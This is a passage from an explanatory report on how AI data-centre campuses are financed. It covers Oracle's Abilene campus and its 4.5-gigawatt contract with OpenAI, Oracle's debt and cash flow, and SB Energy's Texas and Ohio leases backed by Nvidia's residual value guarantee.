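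The announcement might have helped with the other six buildings by making Oracle and the lenders more confident that OpenAI would need the space. Work on those buildings began in March 2025, and the funding followed in May. But someone familiar with the deal had told Coen in January that the owners were already considering an expansion, and the lenders were relying on Oracle's lease.

Stargate most clearly gave the campus a famous name, which also confused people about who was paying. Kirkland & Ellis called Stargate a "federal government initiative", even though the firm had worked on the financing. O'Brien writes that Trump was the first to announce the Abilene project officially, but Crusoe had announced the first two buildings three months earlier without mentioning OpenAI. The first phase would almost certainly have gone ahead without Stargate LLC, and the second probably would have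 too.

### From one building to eight

Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating on these dates:

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion | Satellite image; Crusoe's statement that the first phase was "live" |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion | Completion date in a permit filing; satellite image |
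| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion | Estimate from satellite images and an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |

Only some of these figures come from Oracle. On 22 April 2026 the company wrote that 200 megawatts were operating in Abilene. On 10 September Magouyrk put the six delivered buildings at 618 megawatts, or 75% of total capacity. The computing power and cost in every row are Epoch AI's own estimates.

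Copies of Epoch AI's report of 17 April 2026 differ on how much of Abilene was then operating. Some give 0.3 gigawatts, and others give 0.6 gigawatts and four buildings. Both figures are for facility power, so 0.3 gigawatts corresponds to two buildings. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it matches both Oracle's April post and Epoch AI's later timeline.

Magouyrk also said that Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in the quarter from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before, which implies about 69,000 from March to May. The two quarters total about 200,000 chips, enough for four buildings of 50,000 each. Oracle had said in early March that the first two buildings were fully operational, so its deliveries are consistent with six buildings by September. But 69,000 chips would not have filled the third and fourth buildings by the end of May, so Epoch AI's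 date for that pair is probably a few weeks early.

The estimate for the last two buildings may also be too early. Epoch AI judged that the eighth building in March 2026 looked much like the third had in September 2025. It assumed that the third had started operating in April, seven months after the September image, and so expected the eighth to start in early November. But its timeline now puts the third building's start in late May, eight months after the image, so the same method gives late November for the eighth.

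On 20 November, Oracle described the campus only as "nearly complete", according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle has therefore confirmed 618 megawatts of capacity, and the full 824 megawatts is a plausible estimate for around the end of the year.

In October 2024, the owners expected Oracle to start moving into the first two buildings in the first half of 2025. In May 2025, they expected the other six to have power by mid-2026. These dates aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because buildings get power before they are fully operational, but the campus will probably reach full operation several months later than the early announcements suggested.

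Oracle (2025) describes Zettascale10, a network that connects chips across several data centres and underlies the Abilene cluster. The campus was useful for large training runs before it was finished. Oracle says that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI and Oracle had considered taking more space on a neighbouring site, which would have raised the campus's facility power from 1.2 to about 2.1 gigawatts. Crusoe began preparing the land before it had a tenant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* dates the first clearing to November 2025.

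On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the plan to expand the Abilene campus. Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* notes that Oracle defended the existing campus and its wider contract with OpenAI but did not address the expansion lease. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, confirmed that the company had considered expanding and decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

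Reported sizes for the lost expansion range from 600 to 900 megawatts. Much of the difference may come from whether a figure measures IT power or facility power. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the two planned buildings at 672 megawatts, and applying its usual multipliers of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 806 to 941 megawatts of facility power.

The reasons for the withdrawal are less clear. Bloomberg cited difficult financing talks and changes in what OpenAI needed. Bad winter weather had also disrupted the liquid cooling at the existing campus for several days. The Information reported that the "real reason" was power, which would not be ready at the new site for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, and Tom's Hardware argues that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware before the buildings opened.

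That argument works only if the new buildings would have had to use the older chips. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to put Rubin chips in them, and projects that they will hold 1.48 million H100-equivalents, 45% more than OpenAI's eight buildings, while using 18% less IT power. OpenAI and Oracle could presumably have waited for the same chips. The delay may still have mattered if OpenAI could get power sooner at other sites, or if Oracle could get better financing there. Katti's statement is consistent with either.

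Bloomberg reported that Nvidia, to keep its rival AMD's chips out of the site, paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it. No deal with Meta followed. On 27 March, three weeks after the first report of OpenAI's withdrawal, Crusoe announced that it would build the two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI. Epoch AI expects the buildings to open in September and November 2027 and to cost $25.5 billion, including chips.

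OpenAI and Oracle could leave easily because they had never finalised the lease. Crusoe carried the risk, since it had been clearing the land for four months without a committed tenant. It quickly found a tenant in Microsoft because large companies were competing for sites with power. In a weaker market, it might have had to stop work or accept a much lower rent.

Oracle has leased the eight existing buildings for 15 years, so it can't simply hand them back if OpenAI changes its plans. OpenAI's liability if it left would depend on its contract with Oracle. Under the ownership reported for Stargate LLC in January 2025, OpenAI would have held 40% of the company that was to develop its campuses, so it would have shared the cost of any site it abandoned. In Abilene, however, it could turn down the expansion and leave the developer to find another tenant.

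## Oracle's contract to supply 4.5 gigawatts

Abilene accounts for less than a quarter of the capacity that Oracle has agreed to supply to OpenAI. Oracle agreed to supply the other 4.5 gigawatts in 2025, under a contract that replaced OpenAI's own building plans. The main new sites are in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Port Washington, Wisconsin; and Saline Township, Michigan. As at Abilene, developers borrow money to construct the buildings, and Oracle rents them. Oracle has had to raise so much money to equip them that its own finances have changed.

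### What is known about the terms

OpenAI announced the deal on 22 July 2025 without giving a price or a start date. It said the new capacity and Abilene would together total more than 5 gigawatts and run over 2 million chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*.

Oracle had already disclosed a contract that fits. On 30 June 2025 it filed remarks in which its chief executive mentioned a new cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. The filing doesn't name the customer. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that the accounting rules don't require it to.

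The better-known figure of $300 billion over five years comes from press reports in September 2025. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, a Russian summary, says the contract starts in 2027, which matches Oracle's filing. But $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, twice the $30 billion in the filing. Payments may grow as campuses open, or OpenAI may have bought more capacity after June. If payments grow from $30 billion in the first year, OpenAI would have to pay an average of $67.5 billion in each of the next four.

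The price looks plausible compared with the cost of building. At Epoch AI's typical costs, 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $135 billion if the figure is facility power and $171 billion if it is IT power. OpenAI would pay roughly twice the construction cost over five years, and Oracle has to cover chips, rent, electricity, staff and interest out of that. In return, OpenAI doesn't have to raise the $135 billion or more upfront.

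| Term | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 4.5 gigawatts, in addition to Abilene | OpenAI's announcement |
| Price | About $300 billion over five years | Press reports |
| Annual revenue | More than $30 billion from fiscal 2028, customer unnamed | Oracle's filing |
| Start | 2027 | Press reports, consistent with the filing |
| Overruns and savings | Shared, in unknown proportions | The Information |
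| Minimum payments | Not public | |
| Right to cancel | Not public | |

Oracle's accounts give some indirect evidence on the minimum payments. Oracle publishes its "remaining performance obligations", or backlog, which is the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. Accounting rules generally exclude work that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. The backlog rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion at the end of August. That increase of $317 billion, in the quarter of the OpenAI announcement, is hard to explain unless most of the reported $300 billion is a firm commitment. The backlog doesn't show what OpenAI would owe if it left early, or whether it could pay.

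The Information reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that Oracle and OpenAI share the extra cost if a project runs late or over budget, and share the savings if it comes in cheaper. If they split the difference equally, and a campus budgeted at $10 billion cost $11 billion, each would pay an extra $500 million. Oracle would pay the whole $1 billion under a fixed-price contract, and OpenAI would pay it under a contract that passed on Oracle's costs.

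The rule makes sense for a customer that influences the design. If OpenAI asks for a different cooling system halfway through construction, it pays part of the bill, which discourages unnecessary changes. Oracle also has a reason to keep costs down, even when it could pass some of them on. The contract gives the two companies some of the effect of a joint venture without requiring them to agree on who owns what. The Decoder calls this a two-way deal in place of a three-way consortium, but both firms still risk their own money on the same campuses.

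### The landlords and their lenders

Vantage Data Centers develops the campuses in Shackelford County and Port Washington. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that banks led by JPMorgan Chase and Japan's MUFG were arranging $38 billion in loans for the two, with $23.25 billion for the Texas campus and $14.75 billion for the Wisconsin campus. In November, Bloomberg reported an $18 billion loan from about 20 banks for the campus in Doña Ana County, which STACK Infrastructure is developing with a local partner, BorderPlex Digital Assets.

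Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the loans they describe are large compared with Abilene's cost. Abilene's eight buildings cost $15 billion, including the owners' equity, for 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. At that rate, buildings for the full 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $56 billion, which the reported loans for just three of the four campuses already match. The new campuses may cost more per gigawatt, or the loans may also cover power plants and capacity beyond the contract.

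Oracle doesn't list its landlords' loans, but its leases are large enough to support them. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to May 2026, disclosed $260 billion in lease commitments that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres. The leases run for 15 to 19 years and should start by fiscal 2029. Spread evenly, that is $14 billion to $17 billion a year. In the invented example of a $10 billion campus, payments on an $8 billion loan were $1.1 billion a year. On the same terms, payments on $56 billion of loans would be $7.7 billion a year. Some of the leases will be for other customers, but the rent could more than cover payments on the reported debt.

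Banks that arrange loans of this size lend the money first, then sell most of the loan in pieces to other banks and to funds, which frees them to lend again. By early 2026, according to press reports, the banks were having difficulty selling the Oracle-related loans. One likely reason is that lenders cap how much they will risk on any one company. A bank that has lent to projects in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico has three borrowers, but all three get their rent from Oracle. In the Form 10-K, Oracle listed "lender concentration limits" among the things that could raise its borrowing costs.

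Slow sales make the next loan harder to get, but a campus whose loan has closed keeps its funding because the arranging banks have already committed the money. That difficulty may have affected the campus that Related Digital is developing in Saline Township, Michigan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, whose funds are among the owners of the Abilene buildings, would not invest in the campus, then expected to cost about $10 billion. According to the report, lenders had pressed for stricter terms because of Oracle's growing debt, and the deal had become less attractive to Blue Owl. Oracle responded that Related Digital had chosen a different equity partner and that the project was on schedule. Both accounts could be true, since Related Digital may have chosen another partner because Blue Owl asked for too much.

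At one site it is leasing, Oracle also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026, according to its Form 10-K. The filing does not name the landlord. The short term suggests a temporary loan until permanent financing was ready. The guarantee also suggests that 15 years or more of promised rent wasn't enough for those lenders, probably because a tenant usually owes nothing until the building is finished.

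### What the contract did to Oracle's accounts

Before 2025 Oracle made most of its money from business software, which earns steady fees and needs few buildings. In fiscal 2025 its operations brought in almost as much cash as it spent on data centres and equipment. In fiscal 2026 it spent $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in. The table shows how this difference, called free cash flow, changed. Its figures come from the Form 10-K and the results Oracle (2026) published in September.

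| $ billion | Year to May 2025 | Year to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Capital spending | 21.2 | 55.7 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5.4 |
| Long-dated customer prepayments, included above | 0 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Free cash flow without them | −0.4 | −28.3 | −16.8 |
| Borrowings at the end of the period | 92.6 | 129.5 | 125.3 |
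| Backlog at the end of the period | 138 | 638 | 664 |

Oracle is building for other AI customers too, so OpenAI is not responsible for all of this. Oracle doesn't publish OpenAI's share of the backlog. If the contract is worth $300 billion and deliveries under it start in 2027, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $664 billion backlog in August 2026, or more if Abilene comes under a separate contract. In August 2025 the same $300 billion would have been about two thirds of the backlog. Oracle has become less dependent on OpenAI since then only because it has signed so much other business.

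No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's $67.4 billion in sales in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI paid it less than $6.7 billion. At $60 billion a year, OpenAI alone would pay nearly as much as all of Oracle's customers paid that year. Oracle expected to earn 12% of its May 2026 backlog of $638 billion, or about $77 billion, within a year, and 34% in the two years after that, or about $108 billion a year. Nearly all the borrowing therefore comes before the income meant to repay it.

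Oracle's borrowings also exclude most of its rent. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins, so Oracle's balance sheet in May 2026 did not include the $260 billion. These leases last about three times as long as the five-year contract with OpenAI that the press reported. If all of them were for OpenAI, that contract would cover $68 billion to $87 billion of the rent and leave Oracle owing at least $173 billion afterwards. The true figure is lower because some of the leases are for other customers. Oracle warned in the Form 10-K that its leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts", and that it might be unable to find new users for the space.

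OpenAI could renew. By 2032 the chips would be old, but the buildings and their power connections would still be useful, and sites with power may still be scarce. Microsoft's quick move into the Abilene expansion shows that such a site was valuable in 2026. Oracle is betting that the market will be similar in 2032.

### Customers and suppliers as lenders

Oracle has found ways to get equipment without borrowing from banks or bondholders. Customers can pay for it in advance or buy the chips themselves, and suppliers can agree to be paid later.

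A prepayment works much like a loan. The customer gives Oracle cash now, and Oracle buys chips with it and later provides computing in return. When more than a year separates payment and delivery, Oracle accounts for the prepayment as partly a loan and records an interest expense at about the rate it would pay to borrow. But the cash counts as coming from operations, so prepayments make free cash flow look better. Without the $11.4 billion that customers paid far in advance between June and August 2026, Oracle's free cash flow would have been about −$16.8 billion, worse than in any quarter of the previous year.

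When a customer buys the chips and places them in Oracle's data centre, Oracle provides the building, power, network and staff. Oracle needs less capital, and the customer bears the loss if the chips lose their value early. Oracle presumably also charges less, since the customer has paid for the most expensive part.

These arrangements apply mainly to newer contracts. Oracle said in March 2026 that it didn't expect to raise more money for most of the business it had added that quarter, because the customers were paying upfront for the chips or supplying them. In June it said the same about most of the $85 billion it had added since. The backlog grew by about $140 billion in the three quarters to August 2026, but the contract with OpenAI dates from the middle of 2025. So even if customers cover the chips for the new business, Oracle may still have to finance the older and larger OpenAI contract.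 Oracle hasn't said which customers prepaid, so OpenAI may be one of them.

In vendor financing, a supplier delivers equipment and accepts payment later. Oracle hasn't disclosed how much it has arranged, or with whom. It sets its targets using net debt, which Oracle (2026) defines as borrowings, vendor financing and lease liabilities minus cash and securities. After May 2026, Oracle also committed to buying $19 billion of cloud equipment over five years.

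### The investor day and the November raise

By the autumn of 2026 investors wanted to know when Oracle would stop borrowing. S&P had cut its debt rating in July to BBB−, one step above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*, and Oracle's shares had lost about 30% of their value since January. A further cut would raise the interest on Oracle's bonds. It could also affect the terms on which Oracle can rent data centres and lead other parties to demand collateral, according to the Form 10-K.

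Oracle answered at an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October. It promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional capital through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt, not counting borrowing to replace debt that falls due. It forecast that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. It also forecast revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, more than three times the figure for fiscal 2026. If OpenAI is paying $60 billion a year by then, it will supply more than a quarter of that revenue and 38% of the growth from fiscal 2026. The $20 billion cap covers only money from the capital markets, so Oracle can still take on vendor financing and new leases.

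Oracle used up the $20 billion within a week. On 2 November it sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, for about $9.9 billion after costs, and notes for about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle's shares fell 9% that day. The notes fall due between 2029 and 2046 and pay 7.0% to 8.65% interest.

Nine months earlier Oracle had borrowed far more cheaply. In February 2026 it sold notes due in 2046 at 6.55%. If the highest rate in November belongs to the longest notes, as is usual, Oracle paid 2.1 percentage points more for money over the same period. Part of the increase may reflect interest rates in general, but the longest notes yielded 3.35 points more than US Treasury bonds, which The Daily Upside describes as typical of junk-rated debt. Investors were still willing to lend at that price. Orders peaked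 at $38 billion, nearly four times what Oracle was selling. (The match with the reported $38 billion in loans for Texas and Wisconsin is a coincidence.)

Oracle's past forecasts are a reason for caution about its promise to stop. In February it had announced plans to raise up to $50 billion and said it did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026 beyond that amount, as Oracle repeated in March. It completed the $50 billion by August, then sold another $10 billion of bonds in November. This was a change of expectation and not a broken promise, and ServerNews notes that Oracle had already announced a goal of raising $40 billion in fiscal 2027, which the November sales completed. Since the OpenAI announcement it has raised these amounts:

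| Date | Shares | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | none | $18 billion |
| February 2026 | $5 billion, preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones | $25 billion |
| June to August 2026 | $20 billion | none |
| November 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $35 billion | $53 billion |

In 14 months, Oracle has raised $88 billion in its own name, nearly twice the $45 billion in equity that the four funders together were reportedly going to put into Stargate LLC. Some of the $88 billion refinanced older debt or served other customers. Oracle also received $4.3 billion from SoftBank in November 2025, when SoftBank bought Ampere, a chip designer in which Oracle had a large stake.

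### "Fully funded"

On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, and called itself "the first hyperscaler fully funded for this investment cycle". It said that the vendor financing it had outlined in October was in place and that any continuing talks with suppliers were "just additional options".

Oracle's statement was unusual because it denied reports that had not yet appeared. Any media reports "that will come out and say the contrary", Oracle wrote, would be wrong. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle posted the statement one minute after the American stock markets closed and did not say which reports it meant. The wording suggests that Oracle expected a story about its talks with suppliers. CNA connects the statement with investors' doubts about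 how much capital Oracle would need and how much it depended on OpenAI.

The shares closed that day at $101.17, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026), and rose as much as 3.3% in late trading. At the closing price, investors who had bought at $116 less than three weeks earlier were down 12.8%, or nearly $1.3 billion in total.

A rough calculation suggests that the claim depends on customers continuing to prepay. At the end of August Oracle had $37 billion in cash and securities, and the November sales added about $20 billion. Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the half-year that begins in December 2027, so the $57 billion has to last for five quarters from September 2026. If Oracle used $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the summer quarter, it would use $27 billion and have $30 billion left for dividends and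 maturing debt. If customers stopped prepaying and nothing else changed, it would use $16.8 billion each quarter and run out of money in the summer of 2027, just as the OpenAI contract was starting.

Neither case is a forecast. Capital spending should peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, which would make each quarter more expensive, but new campuses will also start to bring in revenue. As of May, Oracle had an unused $10 billion credit line, and it could slow some of its spending. On these figures, its claim is credible as long as customers keep paying in advance. Oracle already has the proceeds of the November sales, but it has not yet received these advance payments, some of which may have to come from OpenAI. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) likewise says that fulfilment depends on the construction schedule and on OpenAI using the services it has ordered.

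Oracle also depends on the developers that lease it data centres. It warned in the Form 10-K that if they cannot obtain financing or finish on time, the data centres could open late or cost more.

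## SoftBank's campuses in Texas and Ohio, and Nvidia's guarantee

Oracle's landlords can borrow because Oracle owes them the rent. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy instead leases directly to OpenAI, at a campus in Milam County, Texas, and at a much larger one planned in Pike County, Ohio. Lenders had been reluctant to rely on OpenAI's credit in 2025. The chip company Nvidia has therefore promised to cover part of the landlord's loss on the first half of the Ohio campus if OpenAI fails to pay.

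### A rent discount paid in shares

The quarrel over Milam County ended with SB Energy owning the campus and OpenAI controlling the design. On 9 January 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would lease 1.2 gigawatts there and that OpenAI and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI (2026) also reported $800 million from the investment firm Ares in redeemable preferred equity, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares and which SB Energy can buy back. *MoFo advises on SB Energy investment* (2026), from SoftBank's law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the partnership as "non-exclusive", so OpenAI can use other landlords and SB Energy can take other tenants.

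OpenAI also received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for becoming the main tenant. SB Energy valued them at $3.6 billion when it issued them in January and at $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. The January value was about seven times the $500 million that OpenAI invested. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on the rent and will deduct their cost from its lease revenue. If that cost is $3.6 billion and the lease runs for 15 years, the discount comes to $240 million a year.

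This discount takes no cash from SB Energy. Its other shareholders, mainly SoftBank, bear the expense because their stakes shrink when OpenAI exercises the warrants. SoftBank kept the campus but gave its tenant a share of the owner's gains. The discount is worth only as much as the shares, so if SB Energy does badly, OpenAI could end up paying close to the full rent.

The warrants also distort SB Energy's accounts. Its net loss rose to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from about $250 million a year earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* attributes most of the increase to changes in the estimated value of warrants. OpenAI's warrants gained $1.9 billion between January and June. SB Energy records this gain as a loss because the shares it owes OpenAI have become more valuable, but no money leaves the company.

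### A landlord with no data centre in operation

SB Energy filed a prospectus on 1 September 2026 to list its shares in the United States. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and runs data centres. In June 2026 it was operating about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and batteries in California and Texas. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the prospectus: "No data center capacity is currently in operation."

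SB Energy has three data centre campuses under contract. SoftBank is the customer at Cosmos, in Travis County, Texas, and OpenAI is the customer at the other two. SB Energy expects its first data centre revenue from Cosmos, which will open with about 50 megawatts of IT power, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). About 800 megawatts were under construction when the company filed with the SEC, none of it in Ohio.

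SB Energy's revenue rose 66.4% to $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO* (2026). Its backlog was $439 billion, including $430 billion from data centres. Spread over 20 years, the data centre contracts would bring in $21.5 billion a year, nearly 80 times the company's annualised first-half revenue. Lenders would be relying on a builder that has yet to finish a data centre, as well as on a tenant with heavy losses.

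### The Ohio lease

The Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, lies partly on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant that the US Department of Energy owns. On 17 August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there for about 8 gigawatts of IT power. SB Energy is to build, own and operate the data centres.

Many articles call it a 10-gigawatt campus. That figure is the generating capacity that SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build, which NVIDIA (2026) equates with 8 gigawatts of IT power. A ratio of 1.25 between facility power and IT power is normal, so both figures describe the same campus.

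OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely using the utility AEP's existing equipment, and the last of the capacity in 2032. If the 800 megawatts are IT power and are ready by the end of 2028, SB Energy would have to add 1.8 gigawatts in each of the following four years. By comparison, Abilene's eight buildings have 0.82 gigawatts and will have taken about two and a half years from the first clearing of land.

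The campus needs new power plants and transmission lines for everything beyond its first 800 megawatts. The plan includes a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant for $33 billion and $4.2 billion of grid equipment. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, names SB Energy as the builder of the gas plant. But SB Energy wrote in its prospectus that it does not expect to own or operate the plant. A SoftBank affiliate outside SB Energy is developing it, and as of September nobody had financed or contracted it. Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the plant. It found SB Energy's distance from the project notable because the campus can't succeed without the plant. The regional grid is short of capacity and is unlikely to supply the full load.

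OpenAI starts paying rent only as SB Energy completes capacity. If the campus is late, SB Energy earns nothing from the unfinished parts while interest on its construction loans builds up. OpenAI has also said that the project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Of the five stages of an announced sum, the Ohio campus had therefore reached "contracted" but not "financed" when the companies announced it.

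They did not publish its total cost. In July, press reports had put the buildings and related costs at about $250 billion, and chips could take the total above $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the total would be about $304 billion including chips. Even this lower total is about three fifths of what the joint venture was supposed to invest across the whole country.

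### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia has given SB Energy "residual value guaranties" for leases covering the first 4.25 gigawatts, about five times the size of Abilene. A residual value guarantor promises that an asset will bring in at least a set amount. Nvidia's total payments under the guarantees cannot exceed $105 billion.

News reports disagreed over what the guarantee covers. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, an early Reuters report, said it covers lease payments, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, argued that it protects the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. Dina's description is closer to the terms that Nvidia filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the two overlap, because a data centre's value depends on the rent a tenant will pay.

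Under the guarantee's terms, as described in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026), a claim can arise if OpenAI's affiliate, the tenant, becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease or otherwise fails to make required payments. Nvidia can then take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It generally owes the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia can wait up to a year before choosing, but it has to cover the project's costs in the meantime, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*.

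Each guarantee starts only when its lease begins and the building is ready for service. It can last until the lease's twentieth anniversary, but it ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. The guarantee therefore substitutes for the credit rating that OpenAI lacks. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but that promise may be worth very little if OpenAI becomes insolvent.

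Nvidia first discussed guaranteeing the whole 8-gigawatt campus, for about $250 billion. Its shares fell about 5% in late July when the talks became public, and the companies reworked the terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. The final guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, which would have come to about $133 billion at the original amount per gigawatt. The final cap is a fifth lower, so Nvidia also reduced its exposure per gigawatt.

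The cap still works out to $24.7 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with about $18 billion for the buildings at Abilene. Part of the gap may come from power and transmission costs, which the guarantee also covers, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

Nvidia can extend its support to the other roughly 3.8 gigawatts but doesn't have to. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's report on the prospectus.

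In return, Nvidia becomes the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment for the guaranteed part of the campus, with limited exceptions. It also gets shares in SB Energy, and the $1.5 billion it announced in August is an advance payment for shares it will receive in connection with the listing. TechRepublic puts Nvidia's full commitment at $3 billion in two transactions, one of them at a 10% discount to the offering price.

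### What the guarantee pays on one building

The guarantees cover nine buildings, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a newsletter article based on the companies' filings. Suppose one building costs $12 billion without chips. Lenders supply $9 billion and shareholders $3 billion, and Nvidia guarantees a minimum value of $10 billion. (These figures are invented, but nine such buildings would cost $108 billion, close to Nvidia's cap.) Now suppose OpenAI defaults while SB Energy still owes the full $9 billion, no other tenant comes forward, and the building goes up for sale.

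| State of the building | Sale price | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose | Shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | $11 billion | nothing | nothing | $1 billion |
| Finished | $7 billion | $3 billion | nothing | $2 billion |
| Finished | $3 billion | $7 billion | nothing | $2 billion |
| Unfinished | $3 billion | nothing | $6 billion | $3 billion |

Once the building is finished, Nvidia's guarantee ensures that the landlord gets at least $10 billion, so a lender owed $9 billion is safe at any sale price. The lenders lose money only if the loan is larger than the guaranteed minimum or if Nvidia can't pay. In the earlier example of a $10 billion campus, the guarantor covered only the first $2 billion of the lenders' loss, so they could still lose money if the sale price was low enough.

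The main gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that Nvidia owes nothing on a half-built data centre, which may attract few buyers. If OpenAI failed in 2029 with two buildings finished and three under construction, the guarantee would protect only the loans on the two finished buildings.

The guarantee also does not cover the chips, which could cost more than the building, or the rent SB Energy would have earned above the guaranteed minimum over the rest of the 20 years. Shareholders bear the difference between what they paid and that minimum.

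All nine buildings have the same tenant, so they would probably go on sale together. Nvidia would then owe $27 billion if each sold for $7 billion, or $63 billion if each sold for $3 billion. The lower price is more likely when nine large buildings come onto the market at once.

A buyer may not get this protection. Perera found that the signed guarantee for the first building lets SB Energy sell the building with its lease and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, if the buyer gives up any claim to them. In the $3 billion case, Nvidia would then pay its $7 billion to SB Energy, which would no longer own the building, and the new owner and its bank would take the loss. None of the filings Perera examined shows a landlord using this clause. But a bank lending to a later buyer would need to check who holds the guarantee, because it may no longer apply to the building the bank is financing.

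### Where SoftBank and SB Energy get their share

SB Energy needs equity before it can borrow. Its known sources of equity have to serve all three of its data centre campuses:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SoftBank | $1.0 billion | Raised by May 2026 |
| Ares | $0.8 billion | Raised by May 2026 |
| Nvidia, advance payment for shares | $1.5 billion | Paid in August 2026 |
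| Nvidia, further purchase | $1.5 billion | Depends on the listing |
| Share listing | $5 billion to $7 billion | Planned |
| Total | $9.8 billion to $11.8 billion | |

Nvidia's cap is a rough guide to the cost of the first 4.25 gigawatts. If SB Energy spends $105 billion there, all the money in the table would cover only 9% to 11% of the cost, even if none of it went to Texas. By comparison, the owners at Abilene put in 37%. At the same price per gigawatt, the first 800 megawatts would cost about $20 billion, and the money in the table would cover half of that. SB Energy therefore probably has a plausible way to start the campus, but to finish even the guaranteed half, it will need much more money from SoftBank or other investors, or unusually high debt.

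The listing would supply more than half of the money in the table. SB Energy hoped to list in September at a valuation of up to $50 billion. By late October it was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. It was still pursuing the listing in November, when it filed a third amendment to its registration.

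If the listing raises less than planned, SB Energy would most likely turn to SoftBank. SoftBank mainly owns stakes in other companies, and it can turn them into cash in three ways:

- It can take an ordinary bank loan or sell bonds, which its general credit supports.
- It can pledge shares as security for a loan, as it was discussing with its listed holdings in early 2025.
- It can sell holdings outright, which adds no debt but gives up any later gain.

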